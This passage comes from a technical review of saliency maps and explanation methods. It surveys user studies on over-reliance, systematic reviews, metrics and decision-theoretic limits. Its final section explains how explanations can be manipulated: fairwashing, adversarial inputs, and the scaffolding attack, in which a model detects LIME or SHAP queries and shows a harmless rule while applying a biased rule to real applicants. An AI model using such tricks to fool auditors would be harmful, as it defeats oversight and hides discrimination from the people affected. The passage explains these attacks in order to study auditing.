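In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) studied over-reliance more directly. They recruited 50 online workers for each of 19 experiments and compared four methods: Grad-CAM, the prototype network ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. ProtoTree compares an image with one prototype at a time along the branches of a decision tree. BagNet scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores. The photographs came from ImageNet and a collection of 200 bird species.

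In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and picked the right one. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

| Method and images | Believed right predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the right class, model right | Picked the right class, model wrong |
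|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

In a study by Kim, Meister and colleagues, people who were shown predictions with explanations believed about 60% of the wrong ones. The researchers call this confirmation bias. However, no group judged predictions without an explanation, so some of the agreement may come from a general tendency to say yes.

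In the distinction task, people chose correctly about 40% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. When the model was wrong, they did little better than guessing. With Grad-CAM maps of birds the model had misclassified, people picked the right species 26.4% of the time but identified the model's own answer 53.6% of the time. Faithful maps should produce roughly this result, because they show the evidence the model found for each class, and a model that is wrong has found more evidence for the wrong class.

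BagNet's heat maps are faithful to the model but weren't useful to people. The network adds up the values in each class's map and predicts the class with the highest total, so people only had to pick the reddest of four maps to identify its prediction. But the maps for its leading candidates looked much the same, so people identified the prediction for 50.4% of the birds that the model classified correctly and 30.0% of those it got wrong.

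The problem with the prototype networks was instead that people often didn't see the resemblances these networks rely on. The correlation between people's similarity ratings and the network's scores was 0.06 for ProtoTree, and the researchers found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. A person who doesn't see why two patches are alike can't check the network's reasoning, even with the patches side by side. The researchers had also simplified both kinds of explanation after pilot studies, because the full versions overwhelmed people.

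Participants valued the explanations even though the explanations had not reliably helped them find errors. When they were asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would switch to it, their average answers ranged from 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses to 10.9 for high-risk ones.

HIVE compared people's performance with chance, not with the performance of people who saw only the model's answer. Because the class names were hidden, people without explanations would have had no basis for their decisions. The experiments therefore show how much people could learn from the explanations alone, but not whether the explanations would improve decisions when people can also see the label.

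### Eye disease

Doctors know their field better than lay people know dog breeds, so they might make better use of a saliency map. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs of the retina, from 1,612 patients with diabetes, for diabetic retinopathy, a complication that can cause blindness. They graded without help from the model, with its scores for each grade of severity, or with the scores and an Integrated Gradients heat map.

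According to Ophthalmology 360, a trade publication, doctors caught 79% of moderate or worse cases without help, 88% with the model's scores, and 89% with the scores and heat map. In most cases, the map added nothing to the scores. A review, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reports that doctors were less accurate on patients without the disease when they had the model's help. Most eyes in a screening programme are healthy, so this could offset some of the gain in cases caught.

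The benefit of assistance also depended on experience. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that general ophthalmologists were less accurate than the model without help. With help, they matched it, while retina specialists began to exceed it.

An example in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) shows how doctors can benefit from a model's scores without a saliency map. Two of three doctors working alone saw no disease in an eye with moderate retinopathy. The model's highest score was also for "no disease", but it gave some weight to "moderate", and all three doctors who saw the scores graded the eye correctly.

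### A biased model in the hospital

Regulators have called for explanations partly because they hope doctors will notice when a model is using the wrong evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations have this effect in a randomised trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

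The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without a model and six with one, and about half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three.

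Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the standard model, the maps added only 1.5 points to the effect of the predictions. With the biased model, clinicians did 11 points worse than they had on their own, which is strong evidence of over-reliance. The maps recovered about two of those points, which was not a statistically significant difference.

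Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The trial gives no good evidence that they did, but a moderate benefit is still possible because the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The interval is not consistent with full protection, since even a recovery of 7.2 points is well short of the 11 points lost.

In Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the planted faults made the model give a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The heat map highlighted areas of low bone density. To benefit from the map, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, and then discount the prediction. The map did not show age, so to know which other patients the model would get wrong, the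 clinician also had to work out that low bone density stood for old age.

### Right and wrong explanations

The trial compared a good model with a bad one, but an explanation can also be good or bad whether or not the model's answer is right. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) varied both the correctness of the answer and the quality of the explanation. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each one, a model suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was present.

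Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, or with both. They thought they were using four different models, but the classifier was always the same, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists rated how correct each explanation was, meaning how medically accurate. A written explanation could describe a patient's lungs perfectly and still have little to do with how the classifier reached its answer.

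Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But the average conceals effects in opposite directions:

| Model's suggestion | Explanation | Example | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Poor | Collapsed lung tissue | People notice the error |
| Wrong | Good | Bleeding in the lung | People accept the error |
| Right | Poor | Inhaled food or fluid | People doubt a right answer |
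| Right | Good | Pneumonia | People accept a right answer |

When good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones, combining text with a map raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 4.5 over a map alone. When explanation quality did not match the correctness of the suggestion, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A doctor can't tell in advance which situation applies, so whether explanations help in a real hospital would depend on how often good explanations accompany right answers. We can't estimate that frequency from the study, because the researchers picked cases to cover the whole range of explanation quality.

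Written explanations caused the most over-reliance. When the model's suggestion was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, people with text did better than the other groups, beating those with maps by 6.6 points. Text mostly made people more willing to agree with the model, which helped or hurt depending on whether the model was right.

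Participants still preferred text. They ranked the model with maps last on average, and thought it was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. Perhaps people used the maps more critically because they trusted them less. Explanations also lengthened the average decision, from 36.0 seconds without one to 39.6 with a map and 43.1 with text and a map.

### Highlights in tables and text

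LIME and SHAP have had similar results on data other than images. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study of professional fraud analysts at Feedzai, a financial technology company. The analysts reviewed past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. Their decisions were no better with explanations from LIME, SHAP or a third method than with the model's score alone.

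In another study, people matched documents to a summary as a simplified version of assigning papers to reviewers. Participants who saw highlights from standard explainers made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the model's scores, although most of them thought the highlights had helped. In one example, SHAP did not highlight the detail about rising river levels that distinguished the right document from the others.

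The researchers then built a tool that ignored the model and highlighted similar passages in the two documents. People who used it did better than people who saw standard explanations or the model's scores alone. Nearest examples may have worked on ImageNet for a similar reason, since they gave people something to compare with the photograph. Someone deciding a case may need more information about the case itself, and information about the model is useful only if it provides that.

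### Tasks where maps may help

The most encouraging results for saliency maps come from tasks where people can act on what a map shows. One such task is image retrieval, where a user gives a search system a picture to find others with the same kind of object. The user marks each result as relevant or irrelevant, and the system learns from the marks and searches again. If the user wants forks and the map shows that the system matched the plate, the user knows that marking the result as relevant would teach the system the wrong thing.

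In *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Vasu, Hu and colleagues (2021) had 476 online workers search about 123,000 photographs for 24 kinds of object. Each worker did one search with maps and another, for a different object, without them. Each map was made by covering one block of a result at a time and measuring how much less the result then resembled the query image.

For objects that usually appear in cluttered scenes, workers found 18.9 images per search with maps and 17.7 without, a gain the paper reports as 6.5%. The p-value was 0.09, which counted as significant only because the researchers had set the threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. They had also chosen the 24 objects partly because a pilot study suggested that maps help with varied scenes. For objects in uncluttered scenes, maps made almost no difference.

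The maps also slowed people down. Searches for objects in cluttered scenes took 589 seconds with maps and 441 without, so workers found about 1.9 images per minute with maps and 2.4 without. Workers may have found some of the extra images only because they searched for longer. Maps could still be worthwhile when finding more images matters more than speed.

Saliency maps also show promise for teaching. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mac Aodha and colleagues in which heat maps helped people learn to distinguish butterflies. Learners who later identify butterflies without the model can't over-rely on it, which was a recurring problem in the other experiments. This kind of success shows that a map can direct attention to a distinctive feature, though that feature may not be the one a particular classifier uses.

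Kayser and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not specialists in the task. They also cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which maps showing the location of lung nodules made no difference.

A recent experiment with twelve doctors who had expertise in dermatology leaves the question open. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, used a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts features that doctors recognise, such as "plaque" or "scale", and then makes a diagnosis from them. Each doctor diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. All of them saw the predicted features and could change them with sliders to see how the model's diagnosis changed. Half also saw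 saliency maps.

Doctors who saw saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those who didn't. The model alone was right on 70% of the images. The study had no group without the model, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done as well on their own.

The group with saliency maps gave 49 correct answers out of 60, and the other group gave 45. The researchers tested only whether maps help and got a p-value of 0.09. A test that also allowed for harm would give about 0.18. With only six doctors in each group, one or two unusually skilled people could have produced the difference. If the true benefit is about this large and doctors vary as much as these did, a trial would need roughly 23 doctors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

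The same paper reports a second experiment, in which 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. When the model was less accurate, people with maps chose the best move 83.5% of the time if they left the sliders alone and 86.6% if they used them, compared with 75.7% and 84.3% for people without maps. When the model was more accurate, maps brought no improvement. People with maps chose the best move 83.4% of the time whether or not they used the sliders, and people without maps did so 86.6% of the time if they left the sliders alone and 83.8% if they used them.

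## What the user studies show together

The experiments described so far have mixed results, so anyone could pick a few to argue that saliency maps help people or that they don't. Müller's systematic review covers 68 user studies from 52 publications, the earliest from 2016, found in a February 2024 search. That is far more than earlier reviews, most of which covered only a handful of studies on saliency maps.

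Müller included only studies that used a real neural network and a real explainer on images and measured how well people performed a task. This excluded studies that recorded only trust or preference. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, so the collection includes studies with few participants and no statistical analysis.

Most of the evidence comes from lay people, who took part in at least 42 of the studies and probably in 11 more that didn't describe their participants. Five studies used people with a technical background, six used experts in the subject of the images, and four used AI experts. Most studies (47) used everyday photographs, and only six used medical images. The review is therefore more informative about online workers looking at familiar objects than about doctors looking at scans.

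### How to read the tallies

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared people who saw saliency maps with people who saw no explanation.

| Outcome | Studies reporting it | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to about 155% because a study can report several outcomes. If researchers test a map on two sets of images and it helps on only one, their study counts under both "benefit" and "no effect". The 47 studies account for 73 entries in the table, so at least 13 studies appear in more than one row. Since 33 studies found no effect in some condition, at most 14 found an effect in every condition.

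The tallies also don't measure the size of the effects. A study that found a benefit overall but worse results in one condition adds one to each row. A study with 20 participants counts as much as one with 700, and a study with many conditions has more chances to appear in each row. A "no effect" entry could mean that the maps made no difference, or that the study was too small to detect a difference, as with Im and colleagues' groups of about six people.

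Only 36 of the 68 studies (52.9%) reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, and some of those only stated whether a difference was significant. In the other 32, a reported benefit may be only a difference between two averages, and about half of such differences would favour the maps even if the maps had no effect.

In 27 of the 52 publications, the user study was an addition to a paper that proposed a new technique. This probably affects comparisons between ordinary saliency maps and more elaborate explanations, such as maps combined with concepts. Ordinary maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that made such a comparison, but Müller warns that researchers often design these studies to show off the new method.

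An earlier review by Schemmer and colleagues, which Müller cites, covered explanations of all kinds. It found that people with a model and an explanation did better than people working alone, but no better than people who had only the model. One would expect this pattern if most of the help came from the model's answer.

### When maps help

Whether the maps helped people depended most on the task. Benefits were more common in AI-focused tasks, with the most consistent evidence coming from tasks that asked people to detect a bias. In image-focused tasks, Müller found no convincing evidence that maps help people classify everyday objects, and little sign that they help with harder images such as bird species, medical scans or sonar pictures of mines. The few successes mostly came from studies that compared people with random guessing, which is very easy to beat.

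The task people are given isn't enough to predict whether maps will help them. Colin and colleagues asked the same question in all three of their experiments, and maps helped with the huskies and the leaves but not with the foxes. Müller therefore also classified studies by what participants had to work out, and concluded that maps help when the answer depends on where something is. In a study by Chu and colleagues, for example, maps didn't help people estimate ages from photographs of faces, presumably because people already knew where to look for wrinkles but not how to estimate an age from them.

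A chess study by Puri and colleagues was more encouraging. Experienced players chose moves using saliency maps of the board. One kind of map helped them a great deal, but two others made them play worse because those maps highlighted too few or too many squares.

The two kinds of task are hard to separate, as Müller acknowledges. The review classifies Nguyen and colleagues' experiments as image-focused and HIVE's agreement task as AI-focused, although participants in both judged whether a model's prediction was right. The main difference is that HIVE hid the class names. Reclassifying a few such studies could noticeably change the contrast between the two groups.

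Results also depended on whether the model was right, in opposite ways for the two kinds of task. In AI-focused tasks, maps helped mostly when the model was wrong. One reason, proposed by Yang and colleagues, is that people expect a model to do well on images they find easy. Someone who sees a clear photograph of a horse predicts that the model will detect a horse, so a map can improve that prediction only when the model fails.

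In image-focused tasks, maps helped mostly when the model was right, because they direct people to the evidence for the model's answer. If that evidence is a real sign of disease, a doctor may notice it sooner. But a map highlights something even in a healthy eye, and Müller reports that in Sayres and colleagues' study of eye disease, maps led doctors to diagnose disease that wasn't there.

The first half of this reversal has better evidence than the second. Several AI-focused studies found that maps helped mainly with the model's errors, though not with errors between look-alike classes such as the two foxes. For image-focused tasks, Müller relies on the eye-disease study and four studies in which people learned to tell similar classes apart, but the review itself classifies two of those four as AI-focused. Jabbour and colleagues' trial, which isn't in the review, doesn't show the pattern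 either. Maps helped hospital clinicians no more with the standard model than with the biased one.

If the first half is correct, AI-focused experiments may overstate how much maps help in practice. Suppose maps raise people's accuracy by ten points on the outputs a model got wrong and have no effect on the rest. The average gain would be five points in an experiment where half the outputs are wrong, but only half a point with a model that is wrong on 5% of images.

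### The choice of explainer and the look of the map

The choice of explainer mattered less than one might expect. Of the 38 studies that used more than one kind of saliency map, 18 found that people's performance depended on the kind of map, 9 found no difference, and 11 didn't make the comparison. The differences were clearest when people had to name an object after seeing only the highlighted fragments of an image, which is not how people use saliency maps at work.

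Even making the maps worse often had little effect. In the study of faces, people estimated ages about as well with distorted maps as with normal ones. In a study by Maehigashi and colleagues, well-placed maps made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong.

Müller's explanation, that a map's quality can't matter if people don't need the map for the task, seems right. Baer and colleagues' participants did need the highlights, and their predictions got worse as the highlights became less accurate. On the biased husky classifier, where people had to find out which parts of the image the model used, Colin and colleagues measured a much larger benefit from Grad-CAM than from plain gradients. The explainer's weak overall influence probably comes from averaging over many tasks in which no map would have helped, so it isn't a reason to think that any explainer is good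 enough.

People can also reach different conclusions from two displays of the same attributions. Müller describes a 2024 study by Famiglini and colleagues in which radiologists looked for bone fractures. The more experienced radiologists were more accurate with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones. The less experienced ones did better with an ordinary heat map than with one that used red or blue to show whether a fracture was present. Detail and colour each affected only one group, so these results need repeating before anyone designs software around them.

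Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether a Grad-CAM map was well aligned with an object in a photograph. They displayed the maps as masks that divide the image into important and unimportant parts, as contour lines, or as heat maps with continuous colours. The type of display significantly affected people's judgements. People were more willing to accept a map that extended beyond the object than one that covered too little of it. They were also more willing to accept maps whose values were nearly all very high or very low.

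These judgements concern how a map looks, not what people can do with it. But they show that a researcher can make a map seem better by changing the colour scale or the cut-off, without changing the explainer. They also reveal a problem with automated metrics that convert each map to a mask and compare it with the object's outline. Zhao and colleagues found that people use the gradations in a heat map, which a mask discards.

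### Automated metrics and people

Only 14 of the 68 studies in Müller's review compared automated metrics with people's performance.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three metrics that score a map on how well it highlights the labelled object. The pointing game checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside a box a person drew around the object. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the highlighted region and the box by the total area they cover. The third metric draws a box around the highlighted region and counts the map as correct if the intersection over union of that box and the human-drawn one is more than half.

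They computed these scores for 150 correctly classified images from each dataset and compared them with how often participants judged the label correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15 respectively. A correlation of 0.22 means the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. For Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on the dog images, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged the label correctly even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could see the object in the image.

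These correlations probably understate the true relationship. The study guaranteed only two viewers for each combination of image and explanation, so each image's accuracy figure was very noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. It also left out misclassified images, for which a good map might have mattered more.

Metrics that reward overlap with an object don't measure fidelity. Colin and colleagues compared their Utility scores with scores on Deletion, a test that is meant to measure it. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and the explainers that helped people least on huskies and leaves were among the best on Deletion. The negative trend is only suggestive, because the graph has just 18 points and they reported no coefficient. But poor fidelity, as Deletion measures it, didn't explain why maps failed to help with foxes.

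Kares and colleagues compared more metrics on fewer explainers. The table gives the scores for the maps their participants saw, with the best in each row in bold. The last row gives how far participants' estimates of the classifier's accuracy were from its actual accuracy.

| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion: model's score as top-ranked pixels return | higher | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.87 |
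| Deletion: model's score as top-ranked pixels disappear | lower | 0.13 | **0.07** | 0.13 |
| Monotonicity: match between a pixel's rating and its effect | higher | 0.73 | **0.83** | 0.49 |
| Sparseness | lower | **0.43** | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Entropy | lower | 10.5 | **9.3** | 10.1 |
| Sensitivity to small changes in the image | lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | higher | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |
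| People's average error, in percentage points | lower | **18** | 20 | 21 |

Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics, including two of the three fidelity metrics, but people did best with Grad-CAM. Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness to the model matters most. That recommendation looks unsafe, because an auditor needs a map that would change if the model did, and Guided Backpropagation had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

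They also tested whether people's estimates were better for classes whose maps scored well. They found 12 statistically significant associations out of a possible 21. Better scores went with better estimates in five of these and with worse estimates in seven.

Both results are open to doubt. Sparseness and entropy are both supposed to measure how concise a map is, yet they rank the three explainers in opposite orders, so the paper may have interpreted one of them backwards. Guided Backpropagation's thin outlines look concise, which suggests that the mistake is in sparseness. Reversing it would change the count to seven associations in the expected direction and five in the other. The study also used only 12 classes, and its statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between classes. A class whose accuracy is hard to guess could have a high score on some metric by coincidence,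 and with more than 160 people estimating the same 12 classes, the coincidence would look statistically significant.

A metric that doesn't predict human performance might still measure something else well, but it should at least give consistent results. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested for this consistency with a method from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. They combined four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic, two from a target class such as "tabby cat" and two from other classes. A good explainer should give positive attributions to the two cats and negative ones to the other photographs. One of their metrics, precision, is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the target photographs.

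They then tested whether the explainers ranked in the same order on different mosaics. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. For precision with a ResNet50 network, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. With a VGG11 network, it stayed below 0.6. The metric was therefore fairly consistent, but how consistent depended on the network and the images.

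Different metrics usually ranked the explainers differently, and no explainer did well on all of them. Even a consistent metric can measure the wrong thing. Fresz and colleagues note that an explainer could get a perfect score by highlighting a single pixel in the right photograph. Their experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether a higher score helps anyone.

Many papers introduce an explainer and report only automated metrics. If those metrics correlate weakly with human performance, a better score is almost no evidence that the new explainer is more useful, and if the correlation is negative, choosing the explainer with the best score could leave people worse off. A better Deletion score shows only that removing the highlighted pixels lowers the model's output faster.

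Metrics may still be useful despite these results. Nearly all the comparisons were between established explainers, and a metric that can't rank those may still detect one that produces nonsense. A metric could also predict usefulness on a particular task, but someone would have to check that with people first.

Some user studies don't measure how well people understand or use a model. In 2026, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* still relied on ratings and *ConEx* still relied on a recognition test, while Baer and colleagues' experiment and *Keeping Parts Honest* had people predict a model's output.

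### How much an explanation could add

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to work out how much an explanation could improve decisions, so that researchers can compare the measured gain with the possible gain. For example, if saliency maps improved decisions by two percentage points, that would be much more impressive if the possible gain was three points than if it was 20.

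They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each possible truth and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. With evidence V, this person's average payoff is:

R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

Here v is the evidence in a particular case, a is the action, s is the true state of the world, and u is the payoff. Someone with no evidence about the case can only choose the action that is best on average, which gives a baseline payoff of R(∅).

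An explainer computes its map from the image and the model's output, and the model computes that output from the image. An ideal decision-maker who has the image therefore gains nothing from seeing the output or the map. Nobody who sees all three can do better on average than R(image), so the most that anyone could gain over the baseline is R(image) − R(∅), whichever explainer they use.

People miss some of the information in an image, and a saliency map can help only by reducing what they miss. How much it can help therefore depends on how well people do without it. For example, people already do well on photographs of everyday objects, so a map can add little there.

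In a hypothetical set of 100 scans, 40 show a disease, and each correct answer earns one point. Calling every scan healthy gets 60 right. An ideal reader would get 90 right. A doctor who sees each scan and the model's output, but no map, correctly classifies 30 of the 40 diseased scans and 50 of the 60 healthy ones, for a total of 80. A map can therefore add at most ten correct answers.

Now compare two explainers whose maps are either bright or dim. The table shows how many diseased and healthy scans fall into each combination.

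| Doctor's answer without a map | Map | Explainer A: diseased, healthy | Explainer B: diseased, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | bright | 27, 8 | 20, 8 |
| Disease | dim | 3, 2 | 10, 2 |
| Healthy | bright | 6, 8 | 8, 3 |
| Healthy | dim | 4, 42 | 2, 47 |

A and B are equally informative on their own. Someone who never saw the scans and answered "disease" whenever the map was bright would get 33 + 44 = 77 right with A and 28 + 49 = 77 right with B.

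B improves on the doctor's answers, but A does not. With A, the doctor has already chosen the more common condition in every row, so the best possible total stays at 80. With B, when the map is bright and the doctor said "healthy", disease is more likely, by 8 to 3. Changing the answer in that row gives 20 + 10 + 8 + 47 = 85. B adds five correct answers because it gives information about cases the doctor gets wrong, while A mostly repeats what the doctor knows.

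Getting from 85 to 90 would require reading the scans themselves better. A map might help by drawing the doctor's eye to the right place, and even A could do this. Guo and colleagues therefore separate the information an explanation carries from the information it might help people find in the image. Only an experiment can show how much doctors would gain. If they got 82 right with B's maps, they would have gained two of a possible ten extra correct answers.

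The limit applies to the score people can reach, so people who start with a low score can still improve a lot. If they began with only 50 right, fewer than they would get by calling every scan healthy, a map could in principle take them to 90. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of poor task design, because telling people how common the disease is would help even without a map. The dog experiment by Nguyen and colleagues had this weakness, since every group would have done better by rejecting all the labels.

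Fok and Weld argued that explanations improve decisions only if people can use them to verify the model's answer, and Müller considers the evidence on saliency maps consistent with this. Guo and colleagues disagree. A general warning that a model is unreliable could improve people's decisions by making them rely more on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't help them verify any particular answer.

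They applied their method to two earlier experiments on text. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They did this badly, which left a lot of room for improvement, and highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by ten percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained little that people hadn't already used, and the effects ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one.

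The method would have predicted the second result, but Guo and colleagues already knew the outcome of both experiments, so this isn't a real test of its predictions. On the hotel reviews, highlighting random words raised accuracy by seven points, nearly as much as LIME did. Much of LIME's benefit may therefore have come from something other than the explanation's content, such as closer reading.

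The method is harder to apply to images. No two photographs are identical, so a naive calculation assumes that each one reveals the right answer with certainty, which makes the ideal score 100%. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar images, but the estimated limit then depends on the grouping. The limit would also be too low for a doctor who has examined the patient and knows things that aren't in the scan. For such cases, Guo and colleagues add the doctor's decisions to the ideal reader's evidence and recalculate the limit.

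In the last example, the task was to decide whether a language model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed the model's most active internal features. Three features provided nearly all the information an ideal auditor could use. But when another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human auditor, its accuracy rose by only two percentage points with three features and four points with five.

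## How explanations can be manipulated

Carmichael and Scheirer consider a company that, unlike the model owners in the experiments described so far, is trying to hide something. It uses a black-box model to make decisions about customers, patients or employees, and an auditor wants to know whether the model uses prohibited information such as race. The auditor can send inputs and see the final decisions, but not the probabilities behind them, and doesn't know what kind of model it is. So the auditor runs an explainer such as LIME or SHAP. Someone at the company wants the explainer to give race a low attribution while the model keeps using race in decisions about real people.

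The deceiver can also be an outsider who controls neither the model nor the explainer but can alter an input before it reaches them. A doctor who looked at the saliency map of an altered scan might draw the wrong conclusion about a model that no one had tampered with.

### What the deceiver changes

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers on such manipulations and the defences against them. The main kinds differ in what the deceiver changes:

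- **The input.** Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) made tiny changes to images that left the classifier's label the same but drastically changed the saliency map.
- **The model.** Heo and colleagues (2019) adjusted the weights of image networks so that their saliency maps changed while their accuracy stayed about the same.
- **The data the explainer relies on.** Baniecki and Biecek themselves (2022) altered the records from which SHAP estimates its attributions, which changed how important a feature appeared without any change to the model.
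- **The explanation itself.** Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) showed that a company could publish a simple, fair-looking set of rules that closely imitates the outputs of its unfair model, a practice known as fairwashing.

Some manipulations change both the model and the input. Viering and colleagues (2019) altered a network so that adding a small sticker to a photograph drastically changed the Grad-CAM map. The network labelled the photograph "otter" with or without the sticker.

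An outsider who wants to manipulate an explanation by changing the input usually needs access to the network's gradients, because most published methods use them. Sarpong and Commey state that a barely visible change to an image can alter a gradient-based map by any amount, although they are summarising earlier work and offer no proof. The company in the audit is in a stronger position because it owns the model. The auditor can choose the inputs and may be able to collect the data independently, but has to take the model as the company presents it.

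### The scaffolding attack

The best-known attack on LIME and SHAP changes the model. Slack and colleagues published it in 2020, and it exploits the off-distribution queries that both explainers make. Carmichael and Scheirer define the deceptive model as follows:

f(x) = biased(x) if d(x) = 1

f(x) = harmless(x) if d(x) = 0

Here d is a detector, a separate classifier that returns 1 if the input looks like a real record and 0 if it looks like one generated by an explainer. The model uses it to apply the biased rule to real people and the harmless rule to artificial queries.

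One of Carmichael and Scheirer's examples uses German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants. The example has a biased rule that accepts men and rejects women, and a harmless rule based only on the share of the applicant's income that would go towards the loan.

Suppose a lender records 20 features for each applicant, and a woman applies for a loan whose repayments would take a large share of her income. SHAP's baseline is a man with low repayments whom the lender accepted, so SHAP queries the model with mixtures of her values and his. Assume the detector classifies every mixture as artificial, and the harmless rule refuses anyone with high repayments. In the table, 1 means refusal.

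| Record sent to the model | Detector | Rule applied | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| His record | real | gender | 0 |
| His record with her gender | artificial | repayments | 0 |
| His record with her repayments | artificial | repayments | 1 |
| Her record with his gender | artificial | repayments | 1 |
| Her record with his repayments | artificial | repayments | 0 |
| Her record | real | gender | 1 |

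Gender gets an attribution of 0 because changing it never changes the output, and repayments get 1 because changing them always does. The attributions add up to the correct output, and nothing in the explanation looks wrong. But the lender refused the applicant because she is a woman, and would have refused her even if her repayments had been low.

The detector doesn't have to be perfect. Two of the mixtures differ from a real record only in gender. If the detector mistook both for real, gender's attribution would rise to just 0.1, and repayments would still get about 0.99. SHAP averages over many mixtures, so those two have little influence on the result.

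The attack works less neatly on a woman with low repayments. The harmless rule would accept her, so every mixture of her values with the baseline's returns 0 (accept), and only her intact record returns 1 (refuse). If all 20 of her values differ from the baseline's, SHAP gives each feature an equal 0.05 share of the refusal. A careful auditor might find the equal shares odd, but they don't single out gender.

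If the detector classifies nearly all the altered copies of an applicant's record as artificial, LIME's linear model also describes the harmless rule. Giving more weight to the closest copies doesn't prevent this when those look artificial too.

Both explainers are working properly. They give a reasonable account of how the program responds to the records they send it, but no applicants with those records exist. A scaffolding attack deliberately creates the problem that arose by accident with the two formulas for hospital patients. The attack would fail if explainers sent only records that real applicants could have, because the detector could not then tell the explainers' queries from real applications. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, the detector was less reliable with SHAP than with LIME, which they attribute to SHAP's more realistic queries.

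These demonstrations use extreme rules. In the other two datasets, one biased rule rates defendants as high-risk only if they are African American, and the other predicts a town's crime rate only from its white population. A lender that refused every woman couldn't hide it with this attack, because the biased rule would still decide real applications and anyone could compare the approval rates of men and women. The attack would be more useful to a lender with a moderate gap in approval rates. That lender could attribute the gap to differences in income and offer the auditor's own LIME or SHAP results as evidence.

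### Whether people trust a biased model

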